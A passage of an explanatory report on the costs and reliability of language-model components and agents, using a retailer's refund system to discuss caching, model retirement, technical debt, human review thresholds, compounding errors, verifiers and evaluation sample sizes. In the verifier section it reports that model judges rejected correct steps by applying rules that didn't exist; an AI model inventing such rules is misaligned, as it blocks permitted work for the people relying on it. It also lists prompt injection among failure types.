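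Caching is another source of variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* ran 80 multi-step tasks at temperature zero, one request at a time, with and without reuse of stored calculations. Without reuse, repeated runs matched exactly. With reuse, 37% of one small model's tasks took a different course, and the share rose to 82.5% when the researchers stored the model's internal numbers at lower precision to save memory. On separate arithmetic problems, caching corrected some answers and made others wrong, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. An 80% saving is probably worth this variation to most firms, but an engineer trying to reproduce a fault would need to restore the cache as well as the prompt.

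### What a loop costs in time

Each step an agent takes has to wait for the one before it, so the delays add up. If the model takes four seconds per step, 20 steps take 80 seconds, not counting the time its tools take. A customer might wait that long for a refund, but not for a price to appear on a web page.

Anthropic sells a faster mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. In the example, it would cut the wait to 32 seconds at best and raise the cost with caching from 72 cents to $1.43. Caching also shortens the wait a little. In the evaluation that *Same Request, Different Answer* cites, it cut the wait for the first token of each reply by 13% to 31%.

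Anthropic charges half price for large batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer. That suits an overnight run of refund decisions that each take one call, but not an agent that would have to wait for a batch at each of its 20 steps.

### When the provider changes the model

A software library on the retailer's own server stays the same until somebody updates it, but the provider of a hosted model can retire the version the retailer uses. The retailer then has to move to another version by the deadline, even if the old one worked perfectly.

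The replacement model may be better on average but worse at a particular job. Dingler cites a study that gave the same task to two versions of GPT-4 from 2023. The March version was right 84% of the time, but the June version was right only 51% of the time. The newer version also formatted its answers differently, so the code it wrote no longer ran without changes. Either change could break a component that calls the model, even if nobody had edited the component's own code.

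Changing models can also break the ordinary code around them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.6 ignores the fast mode setting and runs at normal speed, whereas Opus 4.7 returns an error. The cost can change even if the listed price doesn't. eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing* reports that Claude models since Opus 4.7 split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones.

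Some changes come without a planned date. Anthropic's page for the Fable models includes notices that Fable 5 had become unavailable and that the company later restored access. Anthropic also sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models as a safety measure, so a program may not get its answer from the model it requested. This would rarely affect a kettle shop, but it could matter to a laboratory supplier.

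Firms usually prepare for model changes by requesting a specific version, testing its successor before switching and keeping a second provider ready. Requesting a specific version only postpones the change until the provider retires that version, and a second provider means another prompt to maintain and test. A firm can avoid retirement by running a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, but it then has to pay for hardware and staff, and it can't run the strongest models from Anthropic or OpenAI this way.

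### Why parts of the system stop being independent

Programmers normally divide software into modules so that they can change one without checking all the others. If the retailer changes how its program calculates postage, the refund rules should stay the same. That separation is much weaker inside a prompt, because any part of the text can affect any part of the answer. A new sentence about Christmas returns might change how the model handles the return of a damaged kettle in July.

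This problem is older than language models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes it from experience at Google. *Technical debt* means the later work that results from getting software working quickly. The paper's example, which it sums up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is a model that predicts from many inputs. If the pattern of values in one input changes, the best weights for all the others may change too.

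Sculley and colleagues also explain how improving a model can do damage. Suppose the retailer's old model is too strict about gifts, so someone adds "be generous with gifts" to the prompt. A new model that handles gifts correctly might follow the same instruction and approve too much. The fault would appear only after the upgrade, even though a correction made months earlier caused it.

Other systems may depend on the model without its owners knowing. The retailer's fraud team might start using the share of "refer" decisions as a warning sign. A new prompt that refers fewer cases would then weaken fraud detection, and the refund team would have no reason to check. Restricting access to the output prevents this, but other teams then have to ask to use it. Keeping a frozen copy of an input also helps, though Sculley and colleagues warn that the copy goes out of date and each extra version needs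 maintenance.

The firms in the 2015 paper's examples generally trained their own models and could decide when to replace them, whereas an outside company decides when to replace the retailer's model. Much of the system's behaviour now depends on a prompt in ordinary English, which looks easy to understand even when nobody remembers why a particular sentence is there. The prompt is also easy to edit. Dingler describes how in May 2025 one unreviewed change to the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing the prompts and requiring changes to be reviewed.

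Dingler also argues that testing has become harder to justify. Running an ordinary program's tests costs almost nothing, but every test of a prompt requires paid calls, often several per case because the answers vary. If the retailer tests 500 past requests five times each, one round costs about $50 for the single-call component and $1,800 for the 20-step Fable agent with caching. A team can afford $1,800 before a major release but might hesitate to spend it after changing one sentence in the prompt.

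*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) looked for this debt in 159 language-model projects by searching their code for comments in which programmers admitted to a shortcut. About 4% of comments did so, much the same as in older machine-learning projects. The first such comment appeared later in the language-model projects, after a median of 492 days compared with 204 in the older ones, but debt then accumulated quickly.

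Selvanayagam and colleagues also identified three new kinds of debt, including dependence on a particular model and workarounds for the software that runs it. Together these made up 22% of the comments they could classify, but that is only about 32 of 143, so the percentage is uncertain. A different search, *PromptDebt* (2025), found that problems with prompts were the most common kind of debt specific to language models. Both searches miss problems that programmers haven't noticed or written down, which Dingler thinks make up most of the debt.

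### A catalogue of system failures

In November 2025 Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, sorted the ways these systems fail into 15 types. Vinay, a researcher at Microsoft, puts them into three groups of five:

- **Reasoning failures:** invented facts, self-contradiction, plans that stall or loop, overconfidence, and ignoring the limits of a task.
- **Input and context failures:** ambiguous prompts, prompt injection, lost context, unfamiliar subject matter, and conflicting instructions.
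- **System and operational failures:** wrong use of a tool, breakdown of the tool itself, lost communication between agents, output that breaks a business rule, and loss of quality from cutting costs.

The catalogue helps distinguish faults that look alike from outside. If the retailer's agent refunds an item that was never eligible, it may have misread the policy, or the program may have cut the policy from a long prompt to save money. A better model might fix the first problem but not the second. Vinay notes that standard monitoring tracks delays and crashes, so customers will often notice faults like these before the firm does.

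Vinay's proposed remedies are standard prompt templates, checks between steps, and monitoring for changes in the output. Some are expensive. For example, running each request three times to see whether the answers agree triples the cost of model calls, and can still miss an error the model makes consistently.

Vinay built the taxonomy from published research and did not count failures in working systems, so the retailer can't use it to find out which of the 15 types is most common or most costly. The categories also overlap. The paper's summary lists changes between model versions among the 15 types, but the taxonomy leaves them out.

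Vinay concludes that these are failures of systems rather than of models, but traces the five reasoning failures to limits in the models themselves. If all 15 were system failures, better engineering alone could close much of the gap between capability and value. Engineers can catch some of the reasoning errors with checks, but checks add work, and a model that made fewer of these errors would need less checking.

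## How reliable must a model be before it can work unattended?

*Unattended operation* means running a model without a person checking each output before it takes effect. How accurate the model must be for this to be worthwhile depends on what a mistake costs, what checking costs and how many mistakes checking would catch.

### When checking pays for itself

Suppose the retailer's refund component gets 3% of its decisions wrong. Each request it handles saves $6 of staff time and costs $0.10 in model calls. Having a reviewer read a decision before it takes effect costs $2, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors. An uncaught error costs an average of $200 in wrongly paid refunds, disputes and lost customers.

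With review, the retailer's net gain per request is

$6 − $0.10 − $2 − (0.03 × 0.3 × $200) = $2.10.

Without review, it is

$6 − $0.10 − (0.03 × $200) = −$0.10.

Review is worth paying for as long as

error rate × catch rate × harm > cost of review.

For the retailer, that means an error rate above $2 ÷ (0.7 × $200), or about 1.4%. The staff saving and the price of the model don't affect this threshold because they are the same either way.

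| Error rate | Net gain per request with review | Net gain per request unattended |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $2.10 | −$0.10 |
| 2% | $2.70 | $1.90 |
| 1% | $3.30 | $3.90 |
| 0.5% | $3.60 | $4.90 |

A new model that raises accuracy from 97% to 99% lets the retailer stop reviewing, and its gain on 100,000 requests rises from $210,000 to $390,000. If building and maintaining the component costs $140,000 a year, the profit rises from $70,000 to $250,000.

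Once the error rate falls to 1.4%, the firm no longer needs reviewers. The gain doesn't jump at that point, because the model is worth the same with or without review. Below 1.4%, each further cut in errors is worth over three times as much, because nobody is there to catch them. A firm could therefore get little from several generations of models and a lot from the next one, even if the models improved steadily.

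The acceptable error rate depends heavily on how much harm an error does. The retailer could stop reviewing the model's work at an error rate of 14% if each uncaught error cost $20, but the rate would have to fall to 0.14% if each cost $2,000. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an agent which fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. That judgment is right for payments but too strict for tasks where mistakes cost little.

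These calculations also leave out clerks' mistakes. If clerks get 1% of refunds wrong, the old system already loses an average of $2 per request. The component's advantage over it then grows by $2 with or without review, so the 1.4% threshold doesn't change.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. A reviewer who found nothing wrong with the last 50 decisions has good reason to expect the next one to be fine, and may read it less carefully.

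In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

An older experiment more closely resembles reviewing a model's work. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automatic system watched for faults. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system's reliability stayed constant were much worse at noticing the faults the system missed than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. Both groups did well when watching for faults was their only job. A clerk who reviews refunds between phone calls is therefore likely to miss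 more errors than one who only reviews refunds.

Some of these misses are easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many such misses happened because people had got used to answering quickly. When volunteers could correct their last answer, they often did. The retailer could prevent some misses by holding each payment for a minute so that the reviewer can take back an approval.

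The percentages from these laboratory tasks won't carry over to refund decisions, but even a moderate fall in the catch rate changes the result. If the retailer's reviewers caught only 30% of errors, reviewed operation would lose $0.30 a request, which is worse than having no reviewers. Review would pay for itself only above an error rate of 3.3%, up from 1.4%. Before relying on review, the retailer should slip known mistakes into the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch.

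### How errors add up over many steps

An agent has more chances to go wrong than a component that makes one call. If all *n* steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing the task is *p*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 95% of 50-step tasks, it needs about 99.9% reliability per step.

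The retailer's 20-step agent would need about 99.93% per step to get below the 1.4% error rate at which it could work unattended.

The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the formula round to find the number of steps *H* at which an agent's overall success rate falls to *s*:

*H* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*.

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. A test of single steps would show a gain of 0.9 percentage points, though the agent can finish tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

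Real agents break the formula's assumptions in several ways, some of which help.

**Errors cluster in certain requests.** Suppose a tenth of requests are confusing, and the agent gets 10% of steps wrong on those and none on the rest. Its average error rate is 1% per step, but it completes 91% of 20-step tasks. It would complete only 82% if every request had that 1% error rate, because fewer of the errors would fall in tasks that were likely to fail anyway.

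**Accuracy can fall as a task goes on.** *LEAD* (2026) reports that models' accuracy drops rapidly over long sequences even when every step is simple. If an agent is 99% accurate on each of its first ten steps and 97% accurate on each of the next ten, it completes only 67% of tasks. *LEAD* splits the task into isolated steps, each with its own small prompt. This helped more than only shortening the history the model reads, so the retailer might do better to ask "is this item covered?" in a separate call rather than within one long conversation.

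**Agents notice and repair some mistakes.** If an agent catches half of its errors before they matter, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.5%. Success then rises from 82% to 90% over 20 steps, and from 37% to 61% over 100. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* credits much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Repair works well in programming, where an agent can usually undo a bad edit, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as emailing the wrong customer.

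The simple formula therefore gives a poor forecast for any particular agent, but it is still a good reason to distrust a demonstration in which each step looks nearly perfect.

### Average success and consistency

An average success rate doesn't show whether the same tasks fail every time. Two agents that each handle ten kinds of request could both succeed 80% of the time. Agent A might always be right on eight kinds and always wrong on two, while Agent B has an 80% chance of success on any request. If both try each kind five times, A gets all five right on 80% of the kinds, but B does so on about 33% on average.

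A is much easier to use, because the retailer can send the two kinds of request it handles badly to a clerk and let A handle the rest unattended. B might get any request wrong. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore reports how often an agent succeeds on all *k* repeats of a task as well as its average success rate, and sorts tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes or never.

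GPT-5 fell somewhere between A and B, since its results were mixed on only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. METR normally runs each task six times, and GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks. If each run had been an independent coin toss, it would have done so on fewer than 2% of them.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. One benchmark simulates airline customer service, including refunds, and the other, GAIA, tests general assistants on web browsing and work with files. They found that agents that can solve a task often succeed on some runs and fail on others, and that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Over 24 months, the overall reliability score rose moderately on customer service and barely on GAIA, although accuracy improved a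 lot.

That score includes a measure of consistency that averages (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on one task. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1 on this measure, and one that improves from never succeeding to succeeding half the time drops from 1 to 0. The score can therefore stay flat while agents become much more useful. Success on every repeat is the better measure for deciding whether an agent can work unattended, since an agent can't score well on it by failing consistently.

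*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) uses that stricter measure on multi-stage analytical tasks, with three attempts at each. In the group of tasks labelled "B-divert", 11 of 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts, and the best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so on 11% of tasks. In another group, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either on all three attempts or on none. A single average would therefore hide that the same model can be dependable at one kind of work and unproven at another.

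Consistency matters less if the agent can flag the answers that are doubtful. Suppose it flags a fifth of requests as uncertain, and those contain four fifths of its errors. The error rate is then 12% among flagged requests and 0.75% among the rest. By the 1.4% rule, the retailer should review only the flagged requests. It would net $2.86 a request, compared with $2.10 for reviewing everything.

It is unclear whether models can do this reliably. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average accuracy better than earlier models' did. Recent models were also generally better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on the customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA. The retailer's work resembles customer service, so the retailer has some reason for optimism. But the most common violation in those tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

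### Checking and retrying automatically

A *verifier* is a test, rule, person or second model that accepts or rejects an output. A program that can recognise a bad answer can ask for another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this pass@k. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time, as OpenAI's did on two-to-four-hour tasks in October, would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 84% of the time.

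That figure depends on failures being independent and the verifier being perfect. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so no number of retries could have raised its success rate much above two thirds.

A verifier can be worth using even if it misses some errors. Suppose a second model checks the refund decisions, catches 70% of the errors and accepts every correct decision, and the program calls the first model again after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the share of wrong decisions falls from 3% to about 0.9%, which is low enough for the program to run without reviewers. Even if the extra calls triple the model's cost to $0.30, the retailer nets about $3.86 a request.

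Suppose instead that the model makes the same mistake every time it sees a particular request. With up to three attempts, the verifier has up to three chances to accept the wrong answer. If its decisions are independent, about 66% of these errors get through, and the overall error rate is 2%. The retailer would do better to send a request to a clerk after the first rejection, which keeps the rate at 0.9%. Before adding retries, a team needs to know whether its model's failures are random or persistent, because retries help with random failures but can increase errors when failures are persistent.

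Model verifiers also make mistakes. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested models as judges of other agents' steps. They became noticeably worse at finding the first error on the longest runs, though the strongest models declined less than small open ones. The models overlooked small factual mistakes and policy violations in long text, and they rejected correct steps by applying rules that didn't exist.

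Wrong rejections cost money too. If the verifier rejected 5% of the retailer's correct decisions and clerks had to handle them, costs would rise by about $29,000 a year.

### Two time horizons for the same model

METR also publishes time horizons at 80% success, which are much shorter than those at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gives GPT-5's as 25 minutes at 80%, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. For OpenAI's earlier model o3, the horizons were 20 minutes at 80% and 1 hour 32 minutes at 50%.

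If errors arrived at a constant rate throughout a task, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. For GPT-5, it was 5.5 times as long. This is probably because some short tasks are hard for a model for reasons unrelated to their length, so shortening tasks raises its success rate more slowly than a constant error rate would predict.

The stricter figure matters more for software, because an unattended component has no user to throw away a bad answer. Even an 80% success rate is far too low for most unattended work, since one task in five goes wrong.

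METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. In the airline benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, 24 of the original 50 tasks contained errors. If we extend the curve through GPT-5's two figures, its 99% horizon is roughly 30 seconds. That is far outside the range METR can measure, but it gives an idea of how quickly the length of task a model can handle shrinks as the required reliability rises.

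The 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. If the ratio between the two is still what it was for GPT-5, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about nine months after the 50% one. On that view, the need for reliability delays unattended work but doesn't prevent it.

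We have reason to be less confident about real work, because Naam finds that the 80% horizon for tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's data suggest.

Estimates for the strongest models are also imprecise, because METR has few very long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

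### Does each extra nine take the same effort?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that reliability is a "march of nines". He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and that each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes as much work as the first. After a flawless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, Karpathy thought self-driving was close. His team at Tesla later got through perhaps two or three nines in five years, and he still considered the job unfinished.

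Karpathy expects the same gap between demonstration and product wherever a failure can do a lot of harm. He includes serious software, because one mistake could leak the personal data of millions of people.

Even if Karpathy is right about the effort, the return depends on the job. For the retailer, going from 90% to 99% accuracy prevents 9,000 errors a year, worth $1.8 million if nobody would have caught them. Going from 99% to 99.9% is worth another $180,000, and from 99.9% to 99.99% another $18,000. A single-call refund component can work unattended at 98.6% accuracy, so it needs relatively little improvement. The 20-step agent needs more than 99.9% at each step, so its requirements are closer to those of Karpathy's self-driving cars.

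Patel objected that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. Adapting a model to a new industry might then be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because models still have many gaps, but he agreed that software spreads much more easily than cars, since nobody has to build a new vehicle for each copy.

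The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thinks Karpathy underrates self-driving cars. Waymo went from 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. On this view, the cars already work well and are spreading slowly for other reasons, so self-driving would be a weak example of how long it takes to make a technology reliable.

Part of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. Karpathy said that agents "just don't work" and would need about a decade, but he meant something like an employee who learns on the job. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, agrees that such agents weren't about to arrive, but adds that coding agents which run tools in a loop already worked well. The retailer needs only this more modest kind.

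Newer data allow a rough check on how quickly reliability improves. If errors arrive at a constant rate, a tenfold longer time horizon means a tenfold lower error rate per hour of work, which is one more nine of reliability. METR's current trend would then amount to about one nine a year. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks suggest slower progress. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, which implies that the error rate roughly halved in seven months. At that pace, a nine takes about two years, much the same as at Tesla.

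This is only a rough comparison. The OpenAI figure rests on two months' data, and its researchers may have given agents different tasks by October. It also measures time, whereas Karpathy's claim is about effort. AI companies may be putting far more money and computing power into each nine than they did into the one before. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared trends across different kinds of work, including self-driving, though with weaker data for many of them. It found similar exponential trends but at very different levels, so a firm can't judge from progress in programming how close a model is to handling the firm's own work.

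Karpathy also believes that remote staff step in to help driverless cars more often than passengers realise, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. For call centres, he expects firms to start with AI handling about 80% of the volume and passing the rest to people, who would each supervise perhaps five AIs. The refund arithmetic supports a similar arrangement, provided the component is good at choosing which requests to pass on.

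## How can a team test a component that has no single right answer?

The retailer can safely drop human review only if it knows its component gets fewer than about 1.4% of requests wrong. It can measure this fairly directly for refund decisions, because someone who knows the policy can usually say whether to approve or refuse. But suppose the retailer also has a model write the email explaining each decision. There are thousands of good ways to tell a customer that the refund for a kettle is on its way.

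Programmers normally test software by giving it a fixed input and comparing the output with the one they expect. But an email can be good without matching any expected text. The model's output also varies between runs, so passing a test once is little evidence that it works. Nobody has written down every requirement for the email, either. The retailer might ask for a short, friendly message and realize only later that it should never promise a payment date.

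Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how models handle unwritten requirements. They wrote 60 requirements for three tasks, such as writing product descriptions, and left half of them out of each prompt. In 41% of cases, the model met a missing requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 71% for formatting requirements but only 23% for those that apply in particular situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. When they switched between versions of a model, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the missing requirements, almost twice the rate for requirements stated in the prompt.

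Accuracy fell by up to 19% as the prompts grew longer, so writing everything down didn't solve the problem. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones probably follow long instructions better, but a team still can't write down a requirement that nobody has thought of.

### Collecting and labelling cases

The usual replacement for exact tests is an *evaluation set*, a fixed collection of cases with judged answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures. Each task should be clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The set also needs cases where the component should not take a particular action. When Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot, it included questions that the model should answer from memory, because otherwise a model that always searched would have scored well.

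A test set built from failures is good for finding faults, but it can't measure the error rate on live requests because it leaves out the easy ones. The retailer needs a random sample of live requests to measure that rate.

Two clerks should label each case separately and then discuss their disagreements. If they still disagree on 5% of cases, the retailer can't meaningfully claim an error rate below 1%, because it doesn't know what counts as an error in those cases.

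Faulty tests can be as misleading as faulty labels. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after the faults were fixed and it was run with a less restrictive scaffold. Anthropic therefore advises teams to read the records of individual runs before they trust a score.

All this takes a lot of time. Hamel Husain, who teaches a course on evaluation, says it makes up 60–80% of the work on his projects, according to Willison (2025). He considers it part of development, like debugging, so not all of that time is extra.

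### Choosing a judge and checking it

If people charge $2 to mark an email, marking 2,000 emails costs $4,000 each time. A *model judge*, a second model that marks outputs against written criteria, is much cheaper.

How well judges agree with people depends on what they are judging. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the label 96% of the time on questions with objectively correct answers. No judge picked the chatbot reply that experts preferred more than about 85% of the time.

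Raw agreement can make a bad judge look good. If 97% of the retailer's emails are fine, a judge that passes every email agrees with people 97% of the time and is useless. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

That judge's kappa would be 0, and a perfect judge's would be 1. On the chatbot replies, Norman and colleagues report kappas of 0.38 to 0.51, which are 33 to 41 points below the raw figures. Chance agreement can't explain most of this gap, although they attribute the gap to it. With three equally common labels (one reply is better, the other is better, or they tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The raw figures leave out ties and the kappas probably include them, so the judges may mainly be bad at recognising ties.

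Some judges favour an answer because of its position, which a team can detect by showing each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias in the study even though it almost always repeated its own verdicts, so consistency is not evidence of accuracy. Answer length had very little effect on any of the 21 judges, unlike in studies from 2023, but Norman and colleagues tried only one set of instructions. Judges also tend to favour text they wrote themselves, according to research cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026).

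Judges can work very well when they are given specific criteria. In *SecRespond* (2026), judges used a detailed rubric to score agents' responses to cyberattacks and agreed with a human security expert at a kappa of 0.94. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that, even on subjective questions, well-prompted judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that the level of agreement depends on which quality is being judged and how expert the human raters are. The retailer would probably do better to ask a judge whether an email promises a payment date than to ask it for a mark out of ten.

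A model judge can agree well with human raters and still produce false findings. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) had six models score 860 student essays on four topics. The models' average scores agreed with those of trained raters at a kappa of 0.66, conventionally called "substantial". But the models' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002), while the raters' scores showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). The models had slightly overrated the essays on one topic and underrated those on another. Similarly, a judge biased toward one model's style could make a worse version of the retailer's component look better.

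Arawjo recommends having people grade a random sample of at least 30 outputs per version and using their grades to correct the judge's failure rate. Suppose the judge marks 2% of 2,000 emails as failures. People grade a random 200 of the 2,000 and mark 4% as failures, while the judge marks 3% of the same 200 as failures. The corrected failure rate is 2% + (4% − 3%) = 3%, with error bars that account for uncertainty in the correction.

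The judge's marks make each human label go further, but only up to a point. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's marks and people's, then *n* human labels among *N* judged outputs are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

human labels. With *ρ*² = 0.6, the retailer's 200 labels are worth about 435. They can never be worth more than 500, however many emails the judge marks.

### How many cases are enough?

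Suppose the retailer tests *n* random requests and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the retailer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. It takes about 300 requests without an error to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 213 to show that it is below 1.4%.

A component that is good enough can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 1%, it has only a 12% chance of getting through 213 cases without an error. A larger test can allow some errors, but the retailer would need roughly 4,800 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that this component's error rate is below 1.4%.

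Running the same 30 cases ten times is less informative than running 300 different ones, because the repeats give no information about other kinds of request. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the usual error bars are also unreliable below a few hundred cases. If a component makes no errors in 50 cases, the textbook formula gives an error rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, even though the true rate could be almost 6%.

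### Testing again after each change

Comparing two versions takes more cases still. The number per version is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

A team needs about 1,530 cases per version to tell a 3% error rate from a 1.5% one. This sample size limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (z = 1.96) and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power, z = 0.84).

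Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, because hard cases tend to be hard for both. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the number fell by a median factor of 2.15. The last column of the table shows the best case, in which the new version fixes half the old errors and makes no new ones.

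| Old and new error rates | Different cases for each version | Same cases for both, no new errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 per version | 70 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 per version | 150 |
| 3% and 1.5% | 1,530 per version | 515 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 per version | 1,560 |

Improvements therefore get harder to detect as the component gets better. Anthropic's 20 to 50 tasks can be enough early on, when a change often has a large effect, but they are too few for choosing between similar versions. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting support tickets and found that a developer who picked the prompt with the highest score on 20 tickets would choose a worse one 43% of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that averaging several runs of each case also reduces the noise if answers vary a lot between runs.

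A new model may arrive every few months, and the retailer will sometimes have to switch because the provider is retiring the old one. For refund decisions, it can reuse its labels, since the right decision doesn't depend on the model. Running 1,530 cases through the single-call component costs about $31. The emails are more expensive to test because a new model writes new ones. Even with the judge described above, matching 1,530 human labels would take at least 610 new ones for each version, which would cost about $1,200.

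The retailer can do that because it handles 100,000 requests a year. A firm with 5,000 would wait almost four months to receive 1,530 requests, and another model might be out by then. It could reuse old cases, but if it keeps adjusting its prompt to the same ones, its scores will rise faster than its real performance. It needs to set some cases aside for a final test.

When the provider forces a switch, a team mainly needs to know that the new model isn't much worse. Testing each version on about 190 cases would usually reveal a rise in the error rate from 3% to 10%. The team could then try the new model on a small share of live requests. Anthropic reports that teams with evaluation sets can upgrade in days, while those without them face weeks of testing. In its advertisement for a training session, *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), it also states, without giving data, that most teams shipping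 agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product.

### Watching live traffic

Even a well-resourced team can miss a fault before release. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that limited its coding agent's final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of testing found no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April 2026. While investigating users' complaints, Anthropic ran broader evaluations in which it removed individual lines of the prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

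Complaints alone give a biased sample of the retailer's errors, because customers it wrongly refuses will often write in, but those it wrongly pays probably won't. The retailer therefore also needs to check a random sample of live decisions. Checking 50 a week would quickly reveal a severe failure, but it would take about 30 weeks to check 1,530 decisions.

### When a bad result has no obvious cause

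For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on products that use language models. The interviewees' employers ranged from startups to Fortune 500 companies, and most used outside providers' models. The interviews took place between February and May 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The researchers then sorted the transcripts by theme.

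The teams relied heavily on human judgment. Twelve participants described informal "vibe checks", 17 collected feedback from users and 15 worked with subject experts. Thirteen had tried automated tests, but only three were using model judges.

Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning their results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the *results-actionability gap*. One participant's team scored how well answers matched the source documents, but nobody could say what they would do about a score of 0.5. In another case a tester found a chatbot patronising, and the team couldn't tell whether to change its tone, its persona or the length of its replies.

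Suppose the retailer's emails give the wrong deadline for returns. The program may have retrieved an old policy, the prompt may be unclear, or the model may have misread it. The team can put the correct policy into the prompt by hand and run the cases again. If the errors disappear, retrieval was the cause. If not, the team can reword the prompt and then try another model. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, planning evaluation from the start and keeping a shared record of what each change did. But with only 50 cases, the team could try all three changes and still not know which one had helped.

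The study can't show how common the problem is, because the sample is small and the researchers recruited partly through professional networks. It also predates the models of 2026. The researchers argue that vibe checks are a necessary response to how language models behave, rather than a stopgap until better metrics arrive. That is plausible for judging tone or humour, but much less plausible for checking the amount of a refund.

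### Why benchmark scores are a poor guide

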